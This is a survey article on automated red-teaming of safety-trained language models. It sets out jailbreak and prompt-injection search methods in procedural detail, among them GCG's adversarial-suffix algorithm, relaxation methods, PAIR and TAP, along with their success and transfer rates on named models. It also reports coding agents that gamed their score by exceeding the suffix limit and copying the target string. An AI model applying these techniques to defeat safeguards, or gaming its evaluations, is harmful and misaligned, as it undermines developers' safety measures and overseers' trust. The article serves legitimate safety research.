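# Automated red-teaming of safety-trained language models

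## Safety-trained models and the search for prompts that defeat them

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to text. A safety-trained model is one that its developers have trained to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. This training fails on some inputs, and automated red-teaming uses a program, often a second language model, to find them. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines red-teaming more broadly as a structured testing effort, often using an adversary's methods, to find flaws in an AI system. Developers red-team their own models to learn what to fix, and outside researchers do it to check how well a model or a published defence resists attacks.

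Automated red-teaming of safety-trained language models is a branch of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. Before language models, the field dealt mostly with spam filters and image classifiers.

### How a model produces a reply

A language model reads and writes tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token, as in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025):

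P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the tokens in a three-token reply have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the reply has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Softmax never outputs zero, so every possible reply has some probability unless the software discards the least likely tokens before sampling. Each token's probability also depends on the prompt, so rewording the prompt changes the probability of every reply, including those the developer wants to rule out.

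Developers set the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its scores, in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses by far the most text. At each position in a huge collection of documents, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text. This objective does not specifically train it to answer questions or to decline them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model from Meta that received the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The continuation starts with George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida and a law on internet gambling, and ends with facts about the calendar.

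### What safety training changes

Developers usually begin turning a base model into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token training on a small, carefully chosen set of requests with good answers. For safety, they include harmful requests followed by refusals. *Against The Achilles’ Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers on red-teaming, cites an experiment in which adding such examples, amounting to only about 3% of the fine-tuning data, made a Llama model notably safer.

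In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare several replies to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these preferences, so that it can give any reply a numerical score. The language model, called the "policy" in this setting, writes replies to many prompts, and the reward model scores them. A learning algorithm updates the policy's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. If people preferred a refusal over a set of bomb-making instructions, the reward model will tend to score refusals of such requests highly, and the policy will become more likely to refuse them.

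Human comparisons are expensive, and *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) identifies the reliance on human annotation as an obstacle to scaling RLHF. Many developers therefore have a language model judge which responses are less harmful, using written rules. Lin and colleagues list this variant for Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen2. RLHF is now one of several training components. Lambert places it between supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

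Safety training changes how likely a model is to give particular responses, but it may not remove what the model learned in pretraining. NIST warns that attackers can try to recover the abilities that safety training was meant to curb. Developers can't solve this just by training the model to refuse more often, because a model that refuses too readily also rejects harmless questions that contain an alarming word. Lin and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program. Developers have to decide which training prompts the model should refuse, then rely on it to make similar distinctions on prompts it wasn't trained on.

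### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to give help that its training should have made it refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an untrusted party's instructions against those of its user or developer. For example, a web page might tell any AI assistant reading it to forward the user's email. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user works against the intentions of the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against those of the user.

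NIST attributes many prompt injections to language-model applications passing instructions and data through the same channel, a flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. It also uses the term "prompt injection" slightly more broadly, to include instructions that a user types to override those of an application's designer. The same kinds of search can look for either sort of input, and many of the relevant studies test both.

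An automated test involves a target model, which is attacked, and a judge, which decides whether each reply counts as a success for the attacker. The judge may be a simple rule, a classifier, another language model or a person. Some tests also use an attacker model, a language model that writes or refines the attacks. Results are usually summarized as the attack success rate (ASR), which Lin and colleagues define as the number of replies judged compliant divided by the number of adversarial queries in the test set. If the judge counts 50 of 200 as successes, the ASR is 25%. Studies use different judges, and some count harmful goals while others count single attempts, so their ASRs are not necessarily comparable.

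### What the attacker can see

How a search works depends on what the target reveals. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

- **Weights and gradients.** A white-box attacker has the model itself, with its parameters and internal states, and can compute gradients. A gradient shows how a small change in each part of the input would affect some chosen quantity, such as the probability that the reply opens with an agreement. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights has this access.
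- **Outputs with probabilities.** Here the attacker can only send inputs, but gets back the probabilities of tokens along with the text. This is black-box access in its more generous form. Suppose a rewording raises the probability of an agreeing first token from one in a million to one in a thousand. The model will almost certainly refuse both times, yet the attacker can see that the second wording is better.
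- **Text only.** The attacker sees the reply and nothing else. Two flat refusals look alike, even if one of them was a near miss.

Providers can withhold token probabilities, which NIST lists among the measures that may make attacks harder. Attackers can still use the stronger methods, because an input found on one model sometimes works on another, a property called transfer. Someone with text-only access to a commercial system can run a gradient search on a public model and then try the results on the commercial one.

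### Why researchers automated the work

People are good at finding jailbreaks, but the case for automation rests on cost, coverage and the need to repeat the search.

In the human study by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 participants competed online for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. Each challenge combined a task, a model and in many cases a defence, so even an effort of this size covered only a small fraction of the situations a deployed assistant might meet. Lin and colleagues describe manual attacks in general as inventive but lacking systematic coverage.

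Tests need broad coverage because a model that rarely fails in ordinary output may fail often when given other prompts. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) sampled sentences from GPT-2-xl, an older model without safety training, and a toxicity classifier flagged fewer than 1% of them. They then trained a second model to write prompts that draw out toxic text, an approach that dates back to Perez and colleagues (2022). The classifier flagged an average of 31% of the outputs from those prompts.

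Red-teaming results also go out of date quickly. *REPRO* (2026) notes that established attack methods have high success rates on early models such as Vicuna and GPT-3.5 and low ones on Llama-2-Chat and Claude. The International AI Safety Report (2025) found that training against attacks kept improving during 2025 and that success rates for prompt injection fell over time. Every new model, and every further round of training on an old one, needs a new test, and rerunning a program is much easier than reconvening 500 people.

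Automation has not made human red-teamers unnecessary, at least in the comparisons available so far. Nasr and colleagues argue that automated attacks on language models were slow, needed a lot of tuning and often lost to skilled people working by trial and error. Lin and colleagues add that automated searches tend to produce less varied attacks. Researchers had expected results similar to those for image classifiers, where algorithms that needed little computation broke defences far more effectively than any human could.

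### Red-teaming as a search problem

The earliest automated work mostly asked a language model to write test prompts directly. According to *TriPlay-RL* (2026), later researchers added optimisation and search to make this more efficient. Efficiency matters because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different strings of 20 tokens, which is too many to try, and random guessing would fail if useful strings are scarce. A well-known gradient-based method for finding a 20-token suffix makes 512 queries to the target at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all. That is a lot of queries for one short string, but a tiny fraction of the possible strings. The method needs so few because each step uses the results of earlier ones.

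Lin and colleagues describe every such method by three components, which makes it easier to tell the algorithms apart.

The state space is the set of things the search can try. Some methods search over whole prompts. Others leave the harmful request unchanged and search only for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to comply when added to the end of the request.

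The search goal defines what counts as progress. A direct goal is a harmful reply, as recognised by a judge. Many methods use a proxy that is easier to compute, such as a reply that begins with words of agreement. The proxy makes the search faster but sometimes rewards the wrong thing, because a reply can open with "Sure" and still contain nothing useful.

The search operation produces new candidate prompts from earlier ones. It may use gradients to choose single-token swaps, have a language model rewrite a prompt, combine parts of two prompts, or train an attacker model by reinforcement learning.

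Recent work varies each of these components. *REPRO* searches for prompts that succeed often, work across different deployment settings, are short, and lack the obvious markers that trip content filters. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) enlarge the state space by searching over executable programs that generate attacks. A coding agent edits the program after each round of results. On models held out from development, this method raised the average ASR by 17 percentage points over the strongest method they compared it with. *Learning to Coordinate* (2026) places this approach within a wider move towards optimising the testing system itself, and adds a learned controller that decides whether another round of editing is worthwhile.

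### One harmless goal, step by step

Nasr and colleagues describe the search as a loop of four steps in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores them, selects the promising ones and updates the search.

In a simple example, a developer has told a target model never to write the word "marigold". An attacker who sees only text wants to make the model write it.

1. **Propose.** An attacker model writes eight messages. One asks for the word outright, another asks for a list of orange garden flowers, and the rest try other angles.
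2. **Score.** The target answers all eight, and none of the answers contains the word. A judge that can only say yes or no returns eight zeros, and the attacker has learned almost nothing about where to go next. Nasr and colleagues observe that a score of this kind essentially turns the problem into a random search. In their own search-based attack, a separate critic model therefore grades each attempt from 1 to 10. In the toy case, the outright request might get a 1, for a flat refusal, and the flower list a 6, because it includes calendula, a plant also known as pot marigold.
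3. **Select.** The search keeps the flower list, and perhaps one or two weaker candidates so that it does not commit too early to a single idea.
4. **Update.** The attacker model receives the surviving messages together with the target's answers and the grades. Its next eight messages build on them, for instance by asking for the common English names of the flowers on the list.

The loop repeats until the word appears or the attacker uses up its query budget, which is the number of times it may query the target for each goal.

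More access would change how the steps are done, but not their order. An attacker with token probabilities could use the probability of "marigold" as the score, which might rise from 0.0001 to 0.02 over several rounds before the model ever outputs the word. An attacker with gradients could use them to calculate which tokens to replace in the next proposal. In reinforcement learning, the update changes the attacker model's parameters, so what it learns from one attempt carries over to the next. Human red-teamers follow the same loop when they try a message, read the answer and think of a better one.

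The toy case also shows how much the result depends on the judge. If the rule is that the word must occur in the reply, then "I am not allowed to write marigold" counts as a success. Nasr and colleagues encountered a similar problem in an experiment where the aim was to make the target output a term that the attacker could choose. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times in its prompt, because language models tend to echo repeated text. This raised the score, but the score was then a poor measure of the defence under test.

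"Marigold" is a precise goal, but Casper and colleagues point out that red-teamers often start with only a vague one, such as finding "dishonest" or "harmful" text. Before they can begin a search, they have to look at what the model produces, decide what they object to and build a measure of it. Casper and colleagues also note that a developer who had a good classifier from the start could use it to filter the model's outputs directly, which leaves less for red-teaming to add.

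### What a failed search proves

If the target prints "marigold" even once, and the judge was right, this proves that some input defeats the instruction, even if every later attempt fails. It does not show how often ordinary users would come across such an input by accident or, for a truly harmful request, how much the reply would help anyone.

A search that finds no successful prompts is much weaker evidence than one that finds some. Suppose a tester draws 800 prompts independently from a fixed source and all of them fail. By the rule of three, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.4% (3/800) of prompts from that source succeed. This bound covers only that source, but an attacker can use other prompts and will search for the rare ones that work rather than sample typical ones.

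In data from Nasr and colleagues, an automated search with a budget of 800 queries succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that human participants also attacked, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. An automated test would therefore have found no attack in about nine scenarios where one existed. The comparison somewhat favors the human participants, since up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario while the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios; the best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. Still, the search missed attacks that existed, whether because the method was weak or because it was unlucky.

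They conclude that an empirical test can at best fail to show that a defence is broken. NIST similarly says that evaluations in general may underestimate what someone with more time, resources or luck could do. A failed search is still some evidence that a defence works, and the evidence is stronger when the attacker had good access, a large budget and a method designed for the target. Readers can learn very little from an ASR of zero without these details.

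### Which studies answer which questions

A search tests only the inputs it tries, so researchers have also used other methods to study the problem. The results of these methods are not interchangeable. For example, a proof that unsafe replies must remain possible does not estimate how long an attacker would need to find one.

| Kind of study | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
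| Attack experiments | Run a search against chosen models with a stated level of access and query budget | Does this method find jailbreaks on these models, and at what cost? |
| Theory | Derive the properties of a trained model from assumptions about its training | Under what conditions must some unsafe replies remain possible? |
| Experiments on model internals | Read or alter a model's internal states while it refuses or complies | Which internal changes make a model refuse, and how do attacks get around them? |
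| Measurement studies | Vary the judge, the set of harmful requests or the way of counting | How much of a reported ASR reflects the model, and how much the measurement? |
| Tests of defences | Attack a protected model with methods adapted to its protection | Does the defence hold against someone who is trying to beat that defence in particular? |
| Tests of released systems | Attack a product together with its filters and other safeguards | Could these testers defeat this system, at that date and with that much effort? |

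## Searching token by token with access to the model's weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how any change to a prompt alters the probability of any reply. To use this, the attacker needs a goal that can be expressed as a number. Most white-box methods use the probability that the reply opens with a chosen phrase of agreement, and search for an adversarial suffix that raises it.

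### The token-forcing loss

Let x be a harmful request, s the suffix and t = (t₁, …, tₘ) the opening that the attacker wants. The token-forcing loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its reply with exactly these tokens:

L(s) = −log P(t | x, s) = −[log P(t₁ | x, s) + … + log P(tₘ | x, s, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)]

A loss of zero means the model is certain to open this way. The three-token reply in the previous section, which has a probability of 0.36, has a loss of about 1.0. A probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of 6.9, and one in a million gives 13.8.

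In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a target opening that agrees to the request and restates it. A complete harmful answer would be too narrow a target, because it would fit only one request and exclude many other answers that would serve the attacker just as well. A single agreeing word would be too loose, because the search might find a suffix instructing the model to ignore the request and do something harmless, and the model would agree to that instead.

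A compliant opening tends to lead to compliance because the model generates each token based on all the earlier ones, including its own. Text that agrees to a task and restates it usually goes on to perform the task, and safety training seems to affect mainly the first few tokens of a reply. Zou and colleagues describe the model as switching into a "mode" in which it produces the harmful content. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) treat the same idea as a hypothesis in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*. The loss is only a proxy for compliance, so a judge still has to read the whole reply.

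### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Gradients are awkward to use on text because an attacker can't change a token slightly, the way they can make a pixel slightly brighter. An attacker could instead try every possible swap of one token for another and keep the best, but for a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000, changing a single token this way would take 640,000 runs of the model.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method of Zou and colleagues, uses gradients to decide which swaps are worth trying. It represents each suffix token as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 for the token that is present and 0 for all the others. The gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers gives a rough estimate of what each swap would do. The search then runs as follows:

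1. Start with 20 arbitrary tokens, such as a row of exclamation marks.
2. Compute the gradient, which yields estimates for all 640,000 swaps at once.
3. At each of the 20 positions, shortlist the 256 replacements with the largest predicted fall in the loss. This leaves 5,120 swaps.
4. Draw 512 of them at random, and run the model on each resulting suffix to measure its true loss.
5. Make the swap with the lowest loss, and return to step 2.

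Step 4 is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. Many swaps that should lower the loss according to the gradient actually raise it.

Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps, which took the 256,000 evaluations mentioned earlier plus 500 gradient computations. Testing every swap at each step would have taken 320 million evaluations. Even so, Hu and colleagues report that GCG could need up to an hour for a hard request, which made it slow to use for large evaluations or adversarial training.

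The first experiments tested whether an algorithm could make a model output an exact harmful string. GCG succeeded for 88 of 100 strings on Vicuna-7B, an open model trained on ChatGPT's replies, and for 57 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained for safety with RLHF. AutoPrompt, an earlier algorithm, succeeded for 25 and 3, respectively. The two algorithms seem to differ only slightly. At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position and tests replacements only there, while GCG draws its candidates from all positions. When any real attempt by the model to carry out a harmful request counted as success, GCG succeeded on 99% of requests for Vicuna and 56% for Llama-2.

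Zou and colleagues also searched for universal suffixes, which work on many requests. This version of the search sums the gradients and losses over several requests, starting with one and adding the next once the suffix works on all those so far. A single suffix built from 25 requests succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests for Vicuna and 84% for Llama-2. Suffixes fitted to one request each succeeded only 56% of the time on Llama-2, so a good suffix need not depend much on the request it is attached to.

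Later researchers have mostly kept this loop and changed its parts. GCG ranks each swap by the size of the change it makes to the model's input, multiplied by how well that change lines up with the direction that lowers the loss. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that a large change in a poor direction can therefore outrank a smaller one in a good direction, and its algorithm gives priority to direction. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one but still tests the candidates exactly. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) varies where the searched tokens go, for example by placing them in front of the request.

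In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced one run of 500 steps with ten runs of 30, then continued the four most promising suffixes for 50 steps each, for the same total. They chose these suffixes partly by their loss on the hardest requests. The average loss over all requests is misleading here because the search can keep lowering it on requests where the suffix already works. The success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. If the same number of steps can give such different results, one failed GCG run is weak evidence that a model is safe. This fits the conclusion of Nasr and colleagues in 2025 that gradient attacks on language models were still unreliable.

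### Mixtures of tokens and random changes

Other methods use a continuous relaxation, which replaces each suffix token with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, such as 60% of one token and 40% of another. The model can process this mixture because its first layer converts tokens into lists of numbers, which can be averaged. Each step of gradient descent then adjusts all the mixture weights at every position at once.

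At the end, the attacker has to turn every mixture back into one real token. Hu and colleagues found that the loss increased sharply when they took the token with the largest weight, since the optimized mixtures were usually spread over many tokens. In the experiments of Zou and colleagues, two older relaxations, PEZ and GBDA, produced none of the exact strings.

In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) controlled this error by limiting how far each mixture could spread. After every gradient step, their algorithm moves the mixture's weights to the nearest values that are not negative and add up to one, then pushes them towards fewer tokens. In one example, this narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about ten. After 60 seconds per prompt on Vicuna-7B, the method had succeeded on 87% of requests,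 compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. The lead over GCG at that point is weak evidence of a better attack, because the new method processed 25 prompts in parallel and success was judged by a simple text-matching rule. The gain in speed is clearer, as the method reached GCG's results up to ten times faster.

Hu and colleagues made the limit depend on the search's progress. Their algorithm, ADC, allows each mixture about eᵏ tokens, where k is the number of target tokens that the model still predicts wrongly. The limit is about 20 tokens when three are wrong and falls to one when none are. ADC runs from 16 starting points for up to 5,000 steps, with three passes through the model per step, for a total of up to 240,000 passes, or about 93% of the compute GCG uses. ADC had a success rate of 26.5% on an adversarially trained version of the model Zephyr. Earlier token-level methods had scored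 close to zero, which made the model look safer than it was.

Random search uses no gradients. The attacker changes some tokens at random, checks whether the target opening has become more likely, and keeps the change if it has. This requires only token probabilities, so the method also works on some models whose weights are secret. As pure optimization, it is much weaker than GCG. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 published methods, with equal computation, on forcing models to produce random strings of tokens. Averaged over five models, the loss was 4.4 for GCG and 12.3 for a well-known random-search attack. But in real jailbreaking, that attack also relies on a hand-written prompt template and a good starting suffix, and the comparison left both out.

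### Searching with a safety classifier instead of a fixed phrase

A target phrase is only an indirect measure of harm. In *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) used a safety classifier instead. Their method, GBRT, searches for a short prompt that leads the model to an unsafe reply, without specifying the reply in advance.

The prompt starts as a probability distribution over the vocabulary at each of six positions. The algorithm draws a token from each distribution with Gumbel-softmax, which imitates random sampling but, unlike true sampling, has a gradient. This produces a "soft" prompt, in which each position holds a mixture of tokens, usually dominated by one. The target model takes this prompt as input and generates four reply tokens, drawn in the same way. The classifier then estimates the probability that the reply is safe. Because every step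 has a gradient, the algorithm can use backpropagation to work backwards from this estimate, through the reply and the target model, to the prompt, and adjust the prompt to lower the estimate. Developers use the same procedure to train models, but here the weights of both networks stay fixed and only the prompt changes.

This process mostly produces gibberish prompts that no ordinary user would type. One variant therefore adds a realism loss, which penalizes tokens that a pretrained language model gives low probability at that point in the prompt.

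Wichers and colleagues tested GBRT on a small version of LaMDA, an early Google dialogue model, and used a separate, larger classifier to evaluate the results. Of 200 prompts from the basic method, 33% were unique and successful. Adding the realism loss raised this to 86%, apparently because it made the prompts more varied. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning reached 11%. On a version of LaMDA with extra safety training, the basic method reached 18%, compared with 1% for the reinforcement-learning attacker.

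The classifier used in the search was a weak point. It counted 71% of the basic method's prompts as successes, more than twice the share that the independent judge accepted. It read the prompt along with the reply and sometimes labeled a harmless reply unsafe because the prompt was offensive. When the independent judge was given only the reply, the result for the realism variant fell from 86% to 62%. The comparison with reinforcement learning also needs some caution, because Wichers and colleagues tuned their own methods with 500 to 1,000 trials each but varied only a few settings of the rival method. The rival method's prompts were also perfectly coherent, while theirs were not. Finally, a search that covers only four reply tokens cannot find harm that appears only in a long answer.

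### Coding agents that rewrite the algorithm

People designed each of these algorithms, typically by finding a flaw in an earlier one. Panfilov and colleagues gave this job to coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent received a library of the 33 published methods with their results, and a script that scored any new method under a fixed computing budget.

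In each round, the agent read the earlier results, wrote a new search algorithm, ran it and used the score to plan the next one. It did not write any suffixes itself. The agent edited optimizers that use the target's gradients, whereas the AutoRISE agent of Gautam and colleagues edits a program that composes jailbreak prompts.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety filter from OpenAI that reads a message and a safety policy and labels the message safe or unsafe. The attack had to make it skip its reasoning and label a harmful request as safe. The agent developed its methods on one request. Panfilov and colleagues then ran each method afresh on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 300 times as much computation per attack. The agent's best method succeeded on 80% of them, and the best earlier method, I-GCG, on 48%.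 The agent's best method came from the second of two independent runs. The first run produced a quite different algorithm that reached 75%. Success means that the filter let a request through, not that any model answered it.

I-GCG did better than the agent's algorithms on the request used for development, with a loss of 0.02 compared with 0.13 for the agent's best. On the other 40 requests it did worse, with a loss of 0.91 compared with the agent's 0.23.

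In the second experiment, the agent developed its algorithms without seeing the eventual target. It worked on forcing three older open models to output ten random tokens. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so only a better optimizer can help. Panfilov and colleagues then used the algorithms against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection by ignoring instructions in untrusted text. The attack had to make the model output one fixed word instead of answering the user's request. The agent's best method succeeded in all 50 cases, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82% even after tuning. On the 8B version, the agent's best result was 84%, and a different agent, Kimi K2.6, reached 92%.

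The search and the test that produced the 100% figure both handled suffixes as sequences of token IDs, and nothing ensured that the corresponding text would split into the same tokens again. Someone who could only type text might therefore be unable to enter some of these suffixes.

To check whether the agent had only found better settings for old methods, Panfilov and colleagues ran Optuna, a standard program for tuning numerical settings, for 100 trials on each of 25 earlier methods. The agent beat the best Optuna result by its sixth experiment and eventually reached a loss ten times lower. Optuna's settings also overfitted, improving results on the development targets but not on new ones.

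Averaged over five models, the loss on new targets was 1.85 for the agent's best methods and 2.51 for the best method tuned with Optuna. But on Llama-2-7B, plain GCG with tuned settings scored 3.05, better than any of the agent's top methods, and on Gemma-2-2B untuned ADC also beat them. Optuna had worked with only one model, while the agent had worked with three in turn, which probably helped its methods generalize.

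The agents' results depended heavily on access to the library. Claude's best loss was 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 when it started with GCG alone. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03. Both agents still had internet access when they started with GCG alone, and Claude used it to find another published method, so the results might have been worse if the agents had truly started from scratch.

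Most of the gains came from recombining parts of known methods. Claude's best methods for random targets combine ADC with gradient rescaling from a GCG variant, and Kimi independently found the same combination. The few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a stalled search, such as replacing some tokens at random when the loss has stopped falling. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that published attacks could have been improved a lot, and they want any new defence to be tested against at least this kind of automated search.

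The agents also cheated. Late in the first safeguard run, Claude lengthened the suffix beyond the permitted limit, searched for lucky random seeds and started new searches from old solutions. These tricks lowered the score it was minimizing but did not help on new requests. GPT-5.5 found a way to copy the target string into the starting suffix, which the researchers had to forbid. Tests on held-out targets exposed some of the cheating, but people still had to watch the runs.

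In an earlier abstract of the same work, Panfilov and colleagues reported safeguard results of 40% for the agents against at most 10%, and Meta-SecAlign results of 100% against 56%. The agents led in both versions, but by different margins, so the size of their lead is less certain than the fact that they led.

These experiments show that a search with full access can find failures even in a model trained to resist this type of attack. They do not measure the danger from people who lack the weights, because all of the agents' methods need gradients from the target. A white-box search is useful to those people only to the extent that suffixes found on one model also work on another. People who have the weights may not need a suffix at all, since they can fine-tune the model to produce harmful content, as Wichers and colleagues note.

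### Using suffixes on closed models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and then sent the suffixes to commercial models along with 388 new harmful requests.

| Target model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
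| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, a request counts as achieved if at least one suffix worked. For PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues also sampled eight replies per prompt and counted the prompt as successful if any of them complied.

They suspected that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's replies and was partly a copy of it. They also found that longer searches could hurt transfer. It improved during the first half of the 500 steps, then declined as the suffixes began to fit peculiarities of the open models used in the search, even though the loss on those models was still falling slowly.

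Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open models. They used a stricter judge and measured how much the suffixes raised the success rate over the same requests without a suffix. Suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco transferred to some models but hardly at all to those trained with RLHF or with direct preference optimization, which also learns from human comparisons but without a separate reward model. The average gain was zero for three of these models. Suffixes did not transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat either. Models that had learned to refuse from supervised fine-tuning alone were much easier to break, including some that refused nearly every request when it had no suffix.

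Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They argue that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist. The best-of-four column in the table above is a more lenient measure than their averages over three suffixes.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied why results vary so much. They generated 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four open models and tried them on the other requests. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Similarity in meaning between two requests poorly predicted whether a suffix made for one would work on the other.

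The "refusal direction" was a better guide to transfer. It is the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones. Suffixes were more likely to transfer if they pushed the internal state strongly away from this direction, and requests were easier to jailbreak if the model's internal state lay less far along it before a suffix was added. Suffixes from a Llama 3.2 model worked better on the less resistant Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama.

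That pattern suggests searching on a resistant model, as Xiao and colleagues did in 2026 with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their broader search raised the success rate of GCG suffixes from 43% to 81% on GPT-3.5 and from 45% to 57% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but only from 6% to 7% on the open model Gemma-7B. These rates include any requests the targets would have answered without a suffix. Both commercial targets are small or old by late-2026 standards.

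Failed attacks on commercial systems are also hard to interpret. Zou and colleagues thought that a content filter in Claude's chat interface had blocked some of their prompts before they reached the model. They had also warned the companies before publication. Meade and colleagues add that a provider may patch a model against published suffixes without announcing it. When an old suffix stops working on a closed system, an outsider can't tell whether the model has become more robust or the provider has blocked that one attack.

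## Searching over whole prompts and conversations

An attacker without the target's weights can search over ordinary sentences instead of tokens. An attacker model writes and revises the prompts, and the target only has to return text. Readable prompts are also harder to filter out than GCG's strings of odd tokens. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) protected Vicuna-13B with a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. The filter cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 56% to 3%, but that of readable prompts only from 88% to 81%.

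### Revising one prompt at a time

The readable prompts in that test came from Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), the method that Chao and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

1. The attacker model receives a harmful request and a general approach to try, such as role-play, and writes a prompt.
2. The target answers the prompt without seeing any earlier attempts.
3. A judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it is, the search ends.
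4. Otherwise, the prompt, the answer and the verdict go into the attacker's conversation. The attacker writes a short assessment of what to improve, followed by a new prompt.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations per request, each with up to three rounds, for a maximum of 90 queries. They preferred many short conversations because most successes came in the first or second round. Attackers that had more than 50 rounds tended to get stuck repeating themselves.

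PAIR's attacker was Mixtral, an open model with little safety training, and the 100 requests came from the JailbreakBench benchmark. PAIR succeeded on 88% of the requests for Vicuna-13B, 73% for Gemini Pro, 51% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for GPT-4. It mostly failed on Llama-2-7B-Chat (4%), Claude 1 (3%) and Claude 2 (0%). Successful searches on GPT-4 took 24 queries on average. GCG used about 256,000 queries per request and succeeded on 56% for Vicuna and 2% for Llama-2. Zou and colleagues reported a much higher GCG success rate on Llama-2, but they used different requests and a different judge.

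To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues compared six candidates with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 replies. GPT-4's verdicts matched the experts' most often, at 88%, but it wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless replies. They chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, because it wrongly flagged only 7%. However, it missed 47% of the jailbreaks, so PAIR may have succeeded more often than the figures show. False alarms could also make the figures too high, since a judge can make a mistake on any of 90 attempts. They seem to be rare on outright refusals, though, because up to 9,000 queries to Claude 2 produced no successes.

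Larger attacker models did not always succeed more often. With Vicuna as the target, Mixtral as the attacker succeeded on 88% of requests, the much smaller Vicuna on 78%, and GPT-3.5 on 69%. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training interfered with its attacks, and that open models are easier to keep to the required output format.

PAIR's prompts also transferred fairly well to some models. Of those that worked on GPT-4, 71% also worked on Vicuna and 44% on Gemini Pro, but no more than 2% worked on Llama-2 or either Claude model.

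### Trees and populations of prompts

PAIR's conversations run separately, so a promising prompt in one of them gets no extra attempts. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which Mehrotra and colleagues published later in 2023, spends more of its attempts on the better prompts. The attacker writes several revisions of each prompt, and an evaluator model discards any that have drifted from the original request before they are sent to the target. After the target answers the rest, the search continues only from the highest-scoring ones. The paper reports success against GPT-4 Turbo on more than 80% of requests.

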